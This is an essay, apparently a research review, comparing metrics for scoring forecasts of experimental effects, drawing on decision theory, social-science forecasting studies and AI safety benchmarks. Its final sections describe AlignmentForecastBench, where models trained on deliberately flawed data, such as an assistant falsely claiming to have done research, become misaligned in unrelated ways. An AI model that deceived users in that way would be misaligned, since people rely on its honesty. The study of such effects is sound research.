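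Suppose a trial at a cost of 1 point would reveal whether Y works. The laboratory would adopt Y if the trial succeeded and X if it failed, for an expected value of

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 8.5 points.

This is 2.5 points better than adopting X immediately. But a forecaster who gave Y only a 5% chance would calculate 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 6 − 1 = 5.7 points and advise against the trial. Both forecasters expect more from X than from Y, so a metric based only on that order cannot distinguish between the forecasters.

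The probability doesn't have to be exact. A trial that succeeds gains 14 points over adopting X, so it is worth running if 14p is more than 1, where p is Y's chance of success. Any forecast from just over 7% to 30% keeps X ahead of Y and leads to the right decision about the trial. The Brier score penalises forecasts of 5% and 45% equally, since both are 20 percentage points from the truth, but only the forecaster who says 45% would recommend the trial.

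Economists study a more general version, known as Pandora's box. Someone faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost of opening it, and can keep one prize. In 1979, Martin Weitzman found the best strategy. It gives each box a reservation value σ, which solves

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c,

where v is the unknown prize and c is the cost of opening the box. The searcher opens boxes in order of σ, highest first, and stops when a prize is better than the reservation value of every remaining box.

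For Y, the equation is 0.25 × (20 − σ) = 1, so σ is 16. If X also needed a trial costing 1 point, its σ would be 5. The laboratory should therefore test Y first, although X has the larger expected effect. If the forecast for Y were 5% instead of 25%, its σ would be 0 and the laboratory should test X first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a case in which the searcher should open one box first even though another has both a higher expected prize and a lower cost.

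Weitzman's rule shows that a ranking can be enough for a sequence of tests, as long as it ranks by σ. The rule assumes that the searcher must open a box before keeping its prize, whereas a laboratory can adopt X untested. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) gives an example with three boxes that can be kept unopened, where the best strategy opens C first and then opens A or B depending on what was in C. No fixed ranking can express that strategy. But according to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the better of Weitzman's rule and taking the box with the highest expected prize unopened always achieves at least half of the best possible value. For X and Y, Weitzman's rule is worth 7.75 points, 91% of the best possible 8.5.

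### Does better calibration improve a series of choices?

A laboratory faces a bandit problem when it chooses repeatedly and learns from each result only about the option it chose. Thompson sampling, a common strategy, picks each option with a probability equal to the laboratory's current probability that the option is the best one.

Underestimating risky options can be permanently harmful in this setting. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) analyses an example in which safe options succeed half the time and a risky option might succeed three quarters of the time. The decision-maker initially gives a risky option only a 1/T² chance of being that good, where T is the number of rounds. The chance of ever trying a risky option is then at most roughly proportional to 1/T. If a risky option is in fact better, the decision-maker loses about a quarter of a success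 per round, however long the series lasts. The forecaster who gives Y a 5% chance makes the same kind of mistake, and no result can correct it unless Y is tried.

This example is extreme. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that the loss from wrong initial beliefs under Thompson sampling has an upper limit proportional to the size of the error and, apart from logarithmic factors, to the square of the number of rounds. Small errors therefore can't do much harm over a few rounds, but doubling the number of rounds can roughly quadruple the worst case. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds that with two options, even a permanently wrong model causes no long-run loss as long as learning from results pushes beliefs towards the better option. If it pushes them the other way, the loss persists. The long-run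 loss here depends on getting the order right, but the initial numbers affect whether the decision-maker ever collects the results needed to do so.

Experiments on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings with few tests, give mixed evidence on whether calibration helps. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021) calibrated the model after each test by adjusting its uncertainty to match its past errors. In one example, the three starting tests all missed the region containing the lowest value. The ordinary model was overconfident, and the search using it never tested that region. The calibrated model had wider margins of error, and the search using it tested the region and found the minimum.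 On seven further test problems, they report that calibration helped on four, made little difference on two and hurt on one.

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, found no general benefit from a similar adjustment in a much larger study, with 1,000 experiments for each type of model. Better-calibrated types of model tended to find better settings, but within a type, calibration was only weakly related to success. When they multiplied the models' stated uncertainty by factors from 0.01 to 100, performance barely changed under small distortions but fell quickly once the calibration error passed a certain level.

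The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Foldager and colleagues began each search with ten tests, and Deshpande and Kuleshov often used three. Deshpande and Kuleshov also varied this number in their first example:

| Starting tests | Runs in which calibration helped | Search score with calibration (lower is better) | Search score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0.281 | 0.345 |
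| 4 | 80% | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 40% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.082 |

Each experiment ran only five times, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense. With ten results spread over the possible settings, a search is unlikely to miss the best region completely, so its exact margins of error matter less. Calibration probably helps most when it keeps a search from skipping a promising option, as in the decision about whether to test Y.

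*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) adds that accurate separate forecasts for each option aren't enough to make good sequential choices. If Y and a similar technique will probably succeed or fail together, testing Y also gives evidence about the other technique, and separate probabilities don't show this.

### Can a track record correct the numbers?

Defenders of rank measures have a good argument against scoring forecasters mainly on their numbers, even though many decisions need accurate numbers. A funder who has a forecaster's track record can use it to correct errors that preserve the order, but can't repair a wrong order from the forecasts alone.

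One standard correction is isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the values closest to the measured results that keep the forecasts' order, with ties allowed. Forecaster 2 forecast 14 for B and 13 for A, but the measured effects were 12 for B and 20 for A. Because the order is reversed, the correction gives both techniques the average measured effect, 16. Applying it to all three forecasters gives the following squared errors.

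| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 132 | 10.6 | 42 |
| After the best order-preserving correction | 0 | 6.4 | 18.2 |

The correction moves Forecaster 1 from last place to first. After it, a funder relying on Forecaster 2 can't tell whether to back A or B, and Forecaster 3's numbers for B, C, D and E all become 6.5. These scores use hindsight, so they show how useful the forecasts could be with an ideal correction.

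Weather researchers score forecasts this way. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares the CRPS of a conventional weather model and an AI model before and after correcting their forecasts with isotonic regression. The correction sometimes changes which model ranks higher.

Correcting the scale can take little data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a method that groups cases by their scores, measures the average effect in each group, and fits a straight line relating the effects to the scores. The method estimates only two numbers, a shift and a scaling factor. They recommend it when experimental results are scarce and the ranking is reliable.

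A correction can fix a wrong order if the forecaster's errors depend on a known feature and the correction uses that feature. For example, a funder might find that a forecaster always overestimates data filters by 8 points but is right about other techniques. Subtracting 8 points from the filter forecasts would repair the ranking. This takes more data than applying one correction to every technique, because the funder must estimate an error for each type.

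The strongest objection to relying on corrections is that they need many resolved forecasts from similar cases. Suppose Forecaster 1 has made five forecasts like those in the running example, and each measured effect has a standard error of 5 points. Even if the funder knows that the only fault is a single scaling factor, they still have to estimate it. If the true factor is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected forecast for A would then be anywhere from 12 to 28 points. That range is narrow enough to show that Forecaster 1 overstates effects, but too wide to settle a decision with a threshold of 15.

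Probabilities are harder to correct. Foldager and colleagues show that if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of N independent events a probability p, the observed success rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With 20 forecasts of 30%, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so a success rate of 10% or 50% wouldn't prove that the forecaster was miscalibrated. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 2,000 forecasts. Foldager and colleagues warn that a correction based on too few results can make calibration worse, as it did for two of the four types of model they used to tune neural networks.

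Large errors are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives techniques a 5% chance of success but they really succeed 25% of the time, as with Y, then 20 resolved forecasts have a 91% chance of including at least three successes. If 5% is correct, the chance is only 8%. But a laboratory that trusts the forecaster will rarely test those techniques, so it may never get 20 results.

The past cases must also resemble the new ones. Doubling every effect preserves the order, but doubling only the effects of new training methods can change it. If B were such a method and A weren't, the forecasts would be 24 for B and 20 for A, and halving both would still wrongly put B ahead. Forecasters may also correct themselves after seeing the same results as the funder. If Forecaster 1 stops doubling and forecasts 20 for A, a funder who still halves the number will expect only 10. That is less than the 15 points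 needed to justify adoption, so the funder will reject the one technique worth adopting.

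## Do the metrics disagree on real forecasts of experiments?

The best evidence comes from social science. Economists and psychologists have asked thousands of people to forecast the effects of treatments (their word for interventions) and compared the forecasts with the results of large trials. Who forecast best depends on the metric, and so does whether experts did better than people with no training.

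### Experts and online workers

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) describes an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. The 18 treatments, each given to about 550 people, offered different reasons to work hard. Some paid a bonus, some sent money to the Red Cross, and one only told people that many others had scored more than 2,000.

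The forecasters were 208 academic experts, three groups of students and 762 other online workers. They saw the average scores for three treatments and forecast the averages for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope rewarded some forecasters according to squared error, which gave them a reason to report the mean they expected. The researchers avoided prizes for the top performers, which could have encouraged risky forecasts.

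The table shows how far the forecasts were from the measured scores, which averaged 1,941 points, and how well they matched the order of the 15 treatments.

| Group | Absolute error, typical individual | Absolute error, group average | Rank correlation, typical individual | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
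| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Individual experts had much smaller absolute errors than individual online workers but ranked the treatments no better. When each group's forecasts are averaged, the undergraduates have the smallest error and the online workers rank the treatments best. DellaVigna and Pope had planned to score only error size. They added rank correlation after seminar audiences suggested it, and this changed one of their main conclusions. Their published 2018 version still concludes that experts do better than non-experts, except at ranking treatments.

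The cause is an error in the overall level of the forecasts. A quarter of the online workers forecast an average score at least 200 points too low, and almost no expert did. Random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 would miss by 224 points, and the online workers' typical absolute error was larger than that. But a forecaster who is 200 points too low on every treatment still gets the order right. DellaVigna and Pope cite psychological research showing that people are better at comparing things than at judging absolute amounts.

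The online workers therefore resemble Forecaster 1 in the running example, whose numbers were wrong but easy to correct. The best possible shift and rescaling of the forecasts reduces the squared error to (1 − r²) times the variance of the results, where r is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and results. The variance of the 15 scores is about 26,100, and r is 0.95 for the online workers' average forecast and 0.77 for the experts'. This correction would reduce the online workers' squared error from 23,700 to about 2,500, but the experts' only from 12,600 to about 10,600.

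This is only one experiment, and three treatments account for 57 of the 96 points of squared rank difference that give the experts' rank correlation of 0.83. On average, the experts put a 1% chance of winning a dollar per 100 points in fifth place, but it came tenth. They put a very low rate of pay last, but it came eleventh, and they put a donation of 10 cents per 100 points in fourth place, but it came eighth. Random samples of 208 online workers had an average rank correlation of 0.94, so the size of the online group doesn't explain its better result.

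The experts do better on decision loss. Suppose someone wanted the most key presses, whatever the bonuses cost, and chose the treatment with the highest average expert forecast. They would have got 2,132 points per worker, a loss of 56 compared with the best treatment's 2,188. Choosing at random would have given an average loss of 247. If they chose three treatments, the total loss would be only 4 points. If they chose four, it would be 218, because the experts' fourth choice was the donation treatment that came eighth in the experiment.

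### Choosing forecasters

DellaVigna and Pope also tested whether a funder could identify good forecasters in advance. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or publications on a treatment's topic weren't more accurate, although the experts had expected the most cited among them to do better.

Selecting forecasters partly by a short track record worked much better. One of the 15 treatments paid 4 cents per 100 points, and a careful forecaster could estimate its result from the known results for 1 cent and 10 cents. DellaVigna and Pope selected the most promising fifth of the online workers based on their accuracy on this treatment, their confidence, and signs of effort such as the time taken. On the other 14 treatments, the average forecast of 20 selected workers missed by 82 points, compared with 101 for the average forecast of 20 experts.

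Accuracy on the test treatment predicted forecasters' rank correlation less well than their absolute error. People who forecast that treatment accurately tended to expect higher scores in general, which corrected the overall level of their forecasts but not the order in which they ranked the treatments. A funder who selects forecasters by their absolute error on a few known techniques could therefore mostly be selecting people who know how large effects usually are.

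### Why averaging helps

The average of all 208 expert forecasts had a smaller absolute error than 96% of the individual experts. For squared error, part of this benefit is guaranteed, because for any set of forecasts of the same result,

average individual squared error = squared error of the average forecast + average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

The experts' mean squared error of 49,800 is the sum of 12,600 from mistakes they share and 37,200 from disagreement, so disagreement accounts for about three quarters of it. If a funder averages the forecasts of n experts picked at random, the expected squared error is 12,600 + 37,200/n, which is about 20,000 for five experts and 14,500 for 20. DellaVigna and Pope's simulations gave almost the same figures, 20,100 and 14,400. Averaging five experts removes four fifths of the error from disagreement, but adding more similar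 experts cannot remove the error from shared mistakes.

Rank measures offer no such guarantee. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study that left "lost" wallets with strangers. Economists expected 69% of strangers to return an empty wallet, 69% to return one with $13 and 66% to return one with $94. The real figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the $94 wallet, but they expected large sums to make people slightly less likely to return a wallet, when they made people much more likely to. Asking more economists with the same beliefs would only make a wrong ranking more likely.

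### Picking the better of two policies

Averaging forecasts usually improves how well they rank interventions. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis checked whether forecasts from 863 experts identified the better policy in each of 161 pairs. The experts forecast the effects of policies in seven large trials, ranging from cash transfers in Kenya to vaccination campaigns in Sweden.

| Forecast | Correct, all pairs | Correct, pairs whose measured effects clearly differ |
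|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | – |
| Average of 10 experts | 82% | 88% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% | 92% |

Two effects "clearly differ" here if their difference is statistically significant at the 10% level. Accuracy is higher for these pairs partly because chance is less likely to have reversed their measured order. Without ties, pairwise accuracies of 65% and 86% are equivalent to Kendall's taus of 0.30 and 0.72.

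A funder who only asks experts to vote for one of two policies doesn't learn how large a difference they expect, and one of the Swedish pairs shows how much that information can matter. Paying people about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points. Only 55% of experts gave payment the higher forecast, yet averages of ten experts' forecasts favoured payment 95% of the time. If the experts had voted and the other 45% had all chosen information, a majority of ten would have been right only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half right. The averages may have done better because the experts who favoured payment expected larger differences, or because some of the other 45% gave both policies the same forecast.

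The 161 pairs provide less evidence than 161 independent comparisons would, because many of them share a technique. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and one badly misjudged technique can affect nine of them. Otis treated overlapping pairs as independent, which doesn't necessarily bias the 86% but makes it look more precise than it is. Otis also drew the crowds for each trial repeatedly from the same group of experts. The near-perfect results for some pairs show that this group's average was right, but a different group of 30 experts could do worse.

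Evans and colleagues found weaker results in a preliminary review of 104 papers that collected forecasts. They tried six ways of pooling forecasts to choose between policies, including the mean, the median and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. They report only that some of these beat guessing. In the studies for which they had individual forecasts, the correlation between average forecasts and measured effects was 0.28. These effects came from many different experiments, whereas DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters compared treatments within one experiment and knew three of its results. Funders who want to compare very different kinds of safety research should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.28 than to DellaVigna and Pope's higher figure.

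### Experts who make different mistakes

Two groups of forecasters can be equally informed and still suit different decisions. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 Americans. The experiment tested 75 hypothesised effects of interventions meant to reduce partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence.

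Academics and practitioners both did better than the public. Academics less often expected an ineffective intervention to work (fewer false positives), while practitioners missed fewer of the interventions that did work (fewer false negatives). Practitioners were also better at predicting which interventions would do best, and academics at predicting which would do worst.

Whether academics or practitioners are the better forecasters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how many techniques work. In an invented example, 20 of 100 techniques work. An academic wrongly backs 16 failures and misses 10 successes, while a practitioner backs 32 failures and misses 6 successes. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the academic is better, with 26 mistakes against 38. The practitioner misses four fewer successes but backs 16 more failures, so the practitioner is better only if missing a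 success is more than four times as bad as backing a failure. If 50 of the 100 techniques worked and both forecasters kept the same error rates, each would make 35 mistakes, and the practitioner would be better whenever missing a success was worse than backing a failure.

Some of the difference could come from how readily each group predicts that an intervention will work, since predicting success more often produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. A funder who collected probabilities could correct for this by moving the cut-off. But moving the cut-off wouldn't change how anyone ranked the interventions, so if practitioners are better at picking out the most effective ones, they probably also know something that academics don't. Picking out the most effective interventions is the more useful skill for a funder backing only a few safety techniques.

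### Forecasts that are too large

Forecasters in social science usually expect treatments to work better than they do. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed about 53,000 forecasts made on the Social Science Prediction Platform between 2020 and 2024, covering 100 projects. In the 66 projects that had results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

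More confident forecasters on the platform were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributes this to a group of overconfident people, whom the platform could track across surveys. But in the key-pressing experiment, confident students and online workers had smaller absolute errors, although confidence was much less related to rank correlation. A funder should therefore check confident forecasters' past results before giving them more weight.

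Overestimation may partly reflect which studies collect forecasts. Evans and colleagues found that many researchers asked for forecasts only after seeing their own results. Effects close to zero were much more common in papers without preregistered plans. If researchers are more eager to collect forecasts when a treatment has failed, forecasters will look too optimistic even if they are right about treatments in general.

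The remedy is to shrink the forecasts. Suppose past effects averaged m, the true effects of different techniques have a standard deviation of S, and a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of E. If the errors are unbiased, unrelated to the true effects and both follow bell curves, the best estimate from a forecast f is

m + (f − m) × S² / (S² + E²).

With m, S and E all at 5 points, a forecast of 15 becomes 10. Extreme forecasts need this correction even if the forecaster neither exaggerates nor underestimates on average, because very high forecasts tend to be ones where the error happened to be positive. If the forecaster also exaggerates, the funder should correct for that first.

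Shrinking all of one forecaster's numbers by the same factor keeps their order, so it can improve squared error and threshold decisions but not rank correlation or top-k selection.

Shrinking can change the order when forecasts differ in reliability. Suppose a forecaster with errors of 10 points predicts 15 for one technique, and a forecaster with errors of 2.5 points predicts 12 for another. With the same m and S as before, the shrunk forecasts are 7 and 10.6, so the second technique moves ahead. DellaVigna and Vivalt build what they call optimal forecasts similarly, by shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters.

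Researchers use these forecasts to design better experiments. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who expects an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit about a quarter of the people needed. Knowing how the treatments rank by effect size doesn't help researchers choose how many people to recruit.

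Shrinking isn't always right, however. In the key-pressing experiment, the experts' average forecasts were slightly too close together, so a treatment forecast to score 10 points higher than another actually scored about 11 points higher on average. Averaging 208 people's forecasts had already removed most of the extremes. A funder should therefore estimate the correction from past forecasts of the kind it will use, whether averages or individual forecasts.

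### AI forecasts of survey experiments

AI forecasts can also rank effects well but exaggerate their size. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a test in *Nature* in 2026 that covered 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative range of Americans would after reading each version of a survey, and used the difference in answers between versions as its forecast. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation between the forecasts and the measured effects was 0.85 in a 2024 version of the study, and similarly high for unpublished experiments that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

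GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation can't detect this, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Suppose that forecasts and effects both average zero, and that the forecasts are spread k times as widely as the effects. If the correlation is r, the squared error as a multiple of the error from always forecasting zero is

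1 + k² − 2rk.

With r at 0.85, forecasts spread as widely as the effects (k = 1) have 30% of the squared error of predicting "no effect". Forecasts spread twice as widely (k = 2) have 160%. Forecasts do worse than "no effect" whenever k is greater than 2r, here 1.7. Multiplying the forecasts by the best shrinkage factor, r/k, brings their error to 1 − r², or 28%, whatever the value of k. With the correlation of 0.28 that Evans and colleagues found, even ideal shrinking would leave 92%.

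The correlation also depends on the kind of experiment. GPT-4's correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, though they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so its results are a poor guide to how accurate current AI forecasters are.

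### Can experts beat a forecast of "no effect"?

Predicting that nothing works takes no expertise, so it is a natural baseline for forecasts of effect sizes. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) applied this baseline to forecasts of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence people's behaviour. One experiment tested 53 nudges on members of a gym chain, and another tested 22 text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. A third dataset combined 126 trials by two American organisations that design nudges for public policy.

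| Experiment | Average forecast | Average measured effect | Mean squared error of the scientists | Mean squared error of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym nudges (extra visits per week) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu messages (extra vaccinations per 100 people) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Policy nudges (percentage points) | 5.0 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 7.5 |

A forecast of "no effect" wins easily in all three, because the average forecast was more than double the average effect each time. As with Forecaster 1, forecasting exactly double an effect is no better than forecasting zero. In the gym experiment, practitioners at behavioural science companies expected the average nudge to produce 2.5 extra visits a week, but it produced about one extra visit every six weeks.

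Bowen scored individual forecasts, but averaging the scientists' forecasts without shrinking them would still have been less accurate than predicting "no effect". An average forecast has a squared error of at least the square of its overall bias. That square was 5.4, 5.8 and 11.4 in the three experiments, which is more than the whole squared error of "no effect" in each.

Averaging does make a difference in the key-pressing experiment. Bowen compares the economists with a rule that draws straight lines between the three known results and assumes that people care only about their expected pay. The rule's squared error was slightly lower than the typical economist's, 49,865 against 49,884. A simpler rule, which forecasts the average of the three known scores (1,908) for every treatment, has a squared error of about 27,100. But the average of all the experts' forecasts has an error of 12,600,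 less than half as much. Comparing the rules only with individual experts would therefore suggest that a funder should ignore the experts, even though their average forecast is much more accurate than either rule.

The baselines forecast zero for all 53 gym nudges and 1,908 for all 15 treatments, so they can't help anyone choose between them. Squared error doesn't penalise this serious weakness. Bowen measured squared error and bias, so we can't tell from the results whether the practitioners could identify the better gym nudges. If they could, a gym that had already decided to run five nudges should have used their forecasts despite the large squared error. If the gym was deciding whether to run any, and each had to produce an extra visit per week to be worth its cost, "no effect" would have been much better advice. The same advice would be bad for a health service that could send text messages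 almost for free, since the flu messages led to about two extra vaccinations per 100 people.

Climate research gives a similar result. *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* compared forecasts from 242 academics and 574 members of the public with the measured effects of 11 interventions on 6,954 Americans. The interventions aimed to change beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and a sustainable behaviour that takes effort. The academics generally beat the public but not a forecast of "no effect". A metric that compared the academics only with the public would have made their forecasts look more useful than they were.

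Probabilities can have the same problem. Bowen reports that 76 psychologists gave published psychology studies an average 54% chance of producing the same finding when repeated, but only about 32% did. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Yet Evans and colleagues find that average survey forecasts of whether studies will replicate correlate with the outcomes at 0.47, and prediction market forecasts at 0.54. These forecasts are useful for judging which studies to trust, even if the probabilities are too high.

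### How far these results apply to AI safety

DellaVigna and Pope caution that their task was artificial and that forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. Experts might have a bigger advantage where detailed knowledge matters, or where they can run a pilot study first. Safety researchers often have both, since they know how a model was trained and can try a technique on a smaller one. The finding that online workers rank treatments as well as experts might therefore not hold for safety researchers. Everyone also has some experience of what motivates people to work, which helps online workers forecast key pressing but wouldn't help them with neural networks.

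A forecast of "no effect" should be easier to beat when techniques have large effects. For example, it would have missed by 7 and 19 points for the two kinds of training transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues compared. In such cases, the average effect of similar past techniques would be a harder baseline, and so would the effect of the same technique on the previous model. DellaVigna and Pope (2022) found in *Stability of Experimental Results* that assuming results would stay the same predicted results in new settings extremely well, while expert forecasts weren't very informative. But the results did change considerably when the task changed, mostly because the new task added noise, so it isn't safe to assume that a technique will work equally well on a very different model or failure.

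The benefit of averaging may also be smaller for AI forecasters. Averaging removes only the error that comes from disagreement, and 30 answers from the same model will often share the same mistake. If a model has a squared error of 100 and only 10 of that comes from variation between its answers, averaging any number of them can't bring the error below 90. Different models could also share mistakes if their developers trained them on much of the same text. A funder can measure the benefit by comparing the squared error of the average forecast with the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

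## What do existing tests of AI safety forecasts reward?

Tests of forecasts about AI safety are newer than those in social science, and most use only one kind of metric. Two deal with safety directly. They are AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues built for the *Alignment Forecasting* experiments, and TASTE, which Baig and colleagues built. Three more deal with machine learning in general. Wen and colleagues tested predictions of which of two research ideas works better, as did *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026). *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how much a planned change to a model would alter its performance.

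| Test | Forecast | Truth | Metric | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Probability that a dataset will worsen a failure mode | Rise in misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions | Brier score, AUROC, balanced accuracy | Whether to train on a dataset, or which datasets to inspect first |
| Baig and colleagues | Better of two safety proposals | A researcher's preference | Pairwise accuracy | Which proposals to pass on to reviewers |
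| Wen and colleagues | Idea that wins on more benchmarks | Published results | Pairwise accuracy | Which of two ideas to try, if all gaps are similar |
| Mule and colleagues | Idea that scores higher on one benchmark | Leaderboard scores | Pairwise accuracy | The same, for one benchmark |
| Ning and colleagues | Size of a change in performance | Measured change | Absolute error, interval score | Whether a change is worth its cost |

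### Predicting which data will make a model worse

Training a language model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, so reading the data doesn't always show how the model will behave. To build AlignmentForecastBench, Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on datasets from a set of 32. Ten of the datasets have a deliberate flaw in one subject, such as journalism advice in which the assistant falsely claims to have done research. Six contain only harmless questions and answers. The other 16 are ordinary chat data, most with flawed examples mixed in.

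Chen and colleagues then checked the trained models for 16 failure modes, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. Every question has exactly one misaligned answer, and a failure mode counts as worse if the model picks misaligned answers sufficiently more often than it did before training. These answers are only a proxy for how the model behaves in conversation. Each of the 426 test cases is one combination of model, dataset and failure mode. The cases cover the five most capable models and nine datasets, all of which they excluded from the data used to fit their own forecaster.

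That forecaster is a formula with four inputs:

- α, how often the failure mode got worse in past training runs
- γ, how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode, as rated by an AI model
- B, the highest such rating for any failure mode, which indicates how broadly harmful the data is
- b, how often the model already picks misaligned answers before this training

To produce the ratings, one AI model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, which another AI model uses to rate the data. The formula then gives the probability

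p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b,

with each input measured in standard deviations above its average. If all four inputs are average, p is 12%. If the failure mode is one standard deviation more common than average, p rises to 27%. If γ and B are one standard deviation above average instead, p is 48%. The minus sign on γ doesn't mean that data aimed at a particular failure is safer. It appears because γ and B nearly always rise and fall together, and removing γ makes the forecasts no worse.

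Chen and colleagues also gave the four inputs to GPT-5.6 Sol and had it work out the probability itself. For comparison, they trained an open model, Inkling, to make forecasts, once directly on past outcomes and once on examples of its own written reasoning. The last column of this table shows how much each Brier score improves on a constant forecast's.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill against a constant forecast |
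|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with four inputs | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the same inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| α alone | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Inkling trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| Inkling trained on its reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | −2% |
| The same probability every time | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0% |

The constant forecast is the share of positive cases, 95 out of 426 or 22.3%, so its Brier score is 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a forecaster who repeated the 24.6% share from the cases used to fit the formula would have scored almost the same, 0.174.

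**GPT-5.6 Sol is second on AUROC and last on the Brier score.** Even the version of Inkling that ranks cases barely better than chance has a better Brier score. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking is therefore useful, but its percentages aren't, at least until someone corrects them. A laboratory that can inspect the 20 riskiest of 100 datasets could reasonably use either GPT-5.6 Sol or the formula, since the difference between their AUROCs is smaller than the formula's standard error of about 0.03. For a laboratory that rejects every dataset with a predicted risk above 30%, the formula is the better choice. The Brier score doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were too high or too low, so this laboratory couldn't tell which way to move its threshold.

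The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues used 2,336 past outcomes to fit how the formula converts inputs into probabilities, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the inputs and a verbal description of what counts as worse. The gap in Brier scores therefore partly reflects the formula's access to past outcomes. A fairer test would use the same past cases to recalibrate GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts before scoring them.

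### When a good AUROC answers the wrong question

The forecaster that uses only α has an AUROC of 0.713, while none of the 17 leading AI models that Chen and colleagues tested without the four inputs scored above 0.653. But α is the same for every dataset, so it can't help anyone decide which data to use. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the α-only forecaster's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5. It had scored well on the full test because most pairs there compare different failure modes, and some failure modes are much more common than others.

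The formula still has an AUROC of 0.792 within a failure mode, but some of this comes from distinguishing between models. Without the two ratings of the data, the formula gives every dataset the same forecast for a given model, yet its AUROC is still 0.700. A developer choosing among several datasets for one model needs an AUROC that compares only cases with the same model and failure mode. The version without the ratings would score 0.5 on that measure.

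Balanced accuracy, the third metric, is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. Chen and colleagues measure it by resampling the test until half the cases are positive. The formula gets 69.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the inputs gets 48.8%. Because there are 95 positive cases and 331 negative ones, missing one positive case lowers the score as much as 331/95, or about 3.5, false alarms. The metric therefore suits a laboratory that considers a missed failure 3.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a dataset. The right threshold for that laboratory is 1/(1 + 3.5), or about 22%, because balanced accuracy always implies a threshold equal to the share of positive cases. A laboratory that considers missed deception 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection needs a threshold of 2%, and balanced accuracy could favour the wrong forecaster for it.

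None of the three metrics accounts for the size of the harm. In 15% of the positive cases that involve flawed data or real chat data, the rise is less than 1 percentage point. Missing one of these cases counts against a forecaster as much as missing a rise of 40 points.

### What happened when researchers acted on the forecasts

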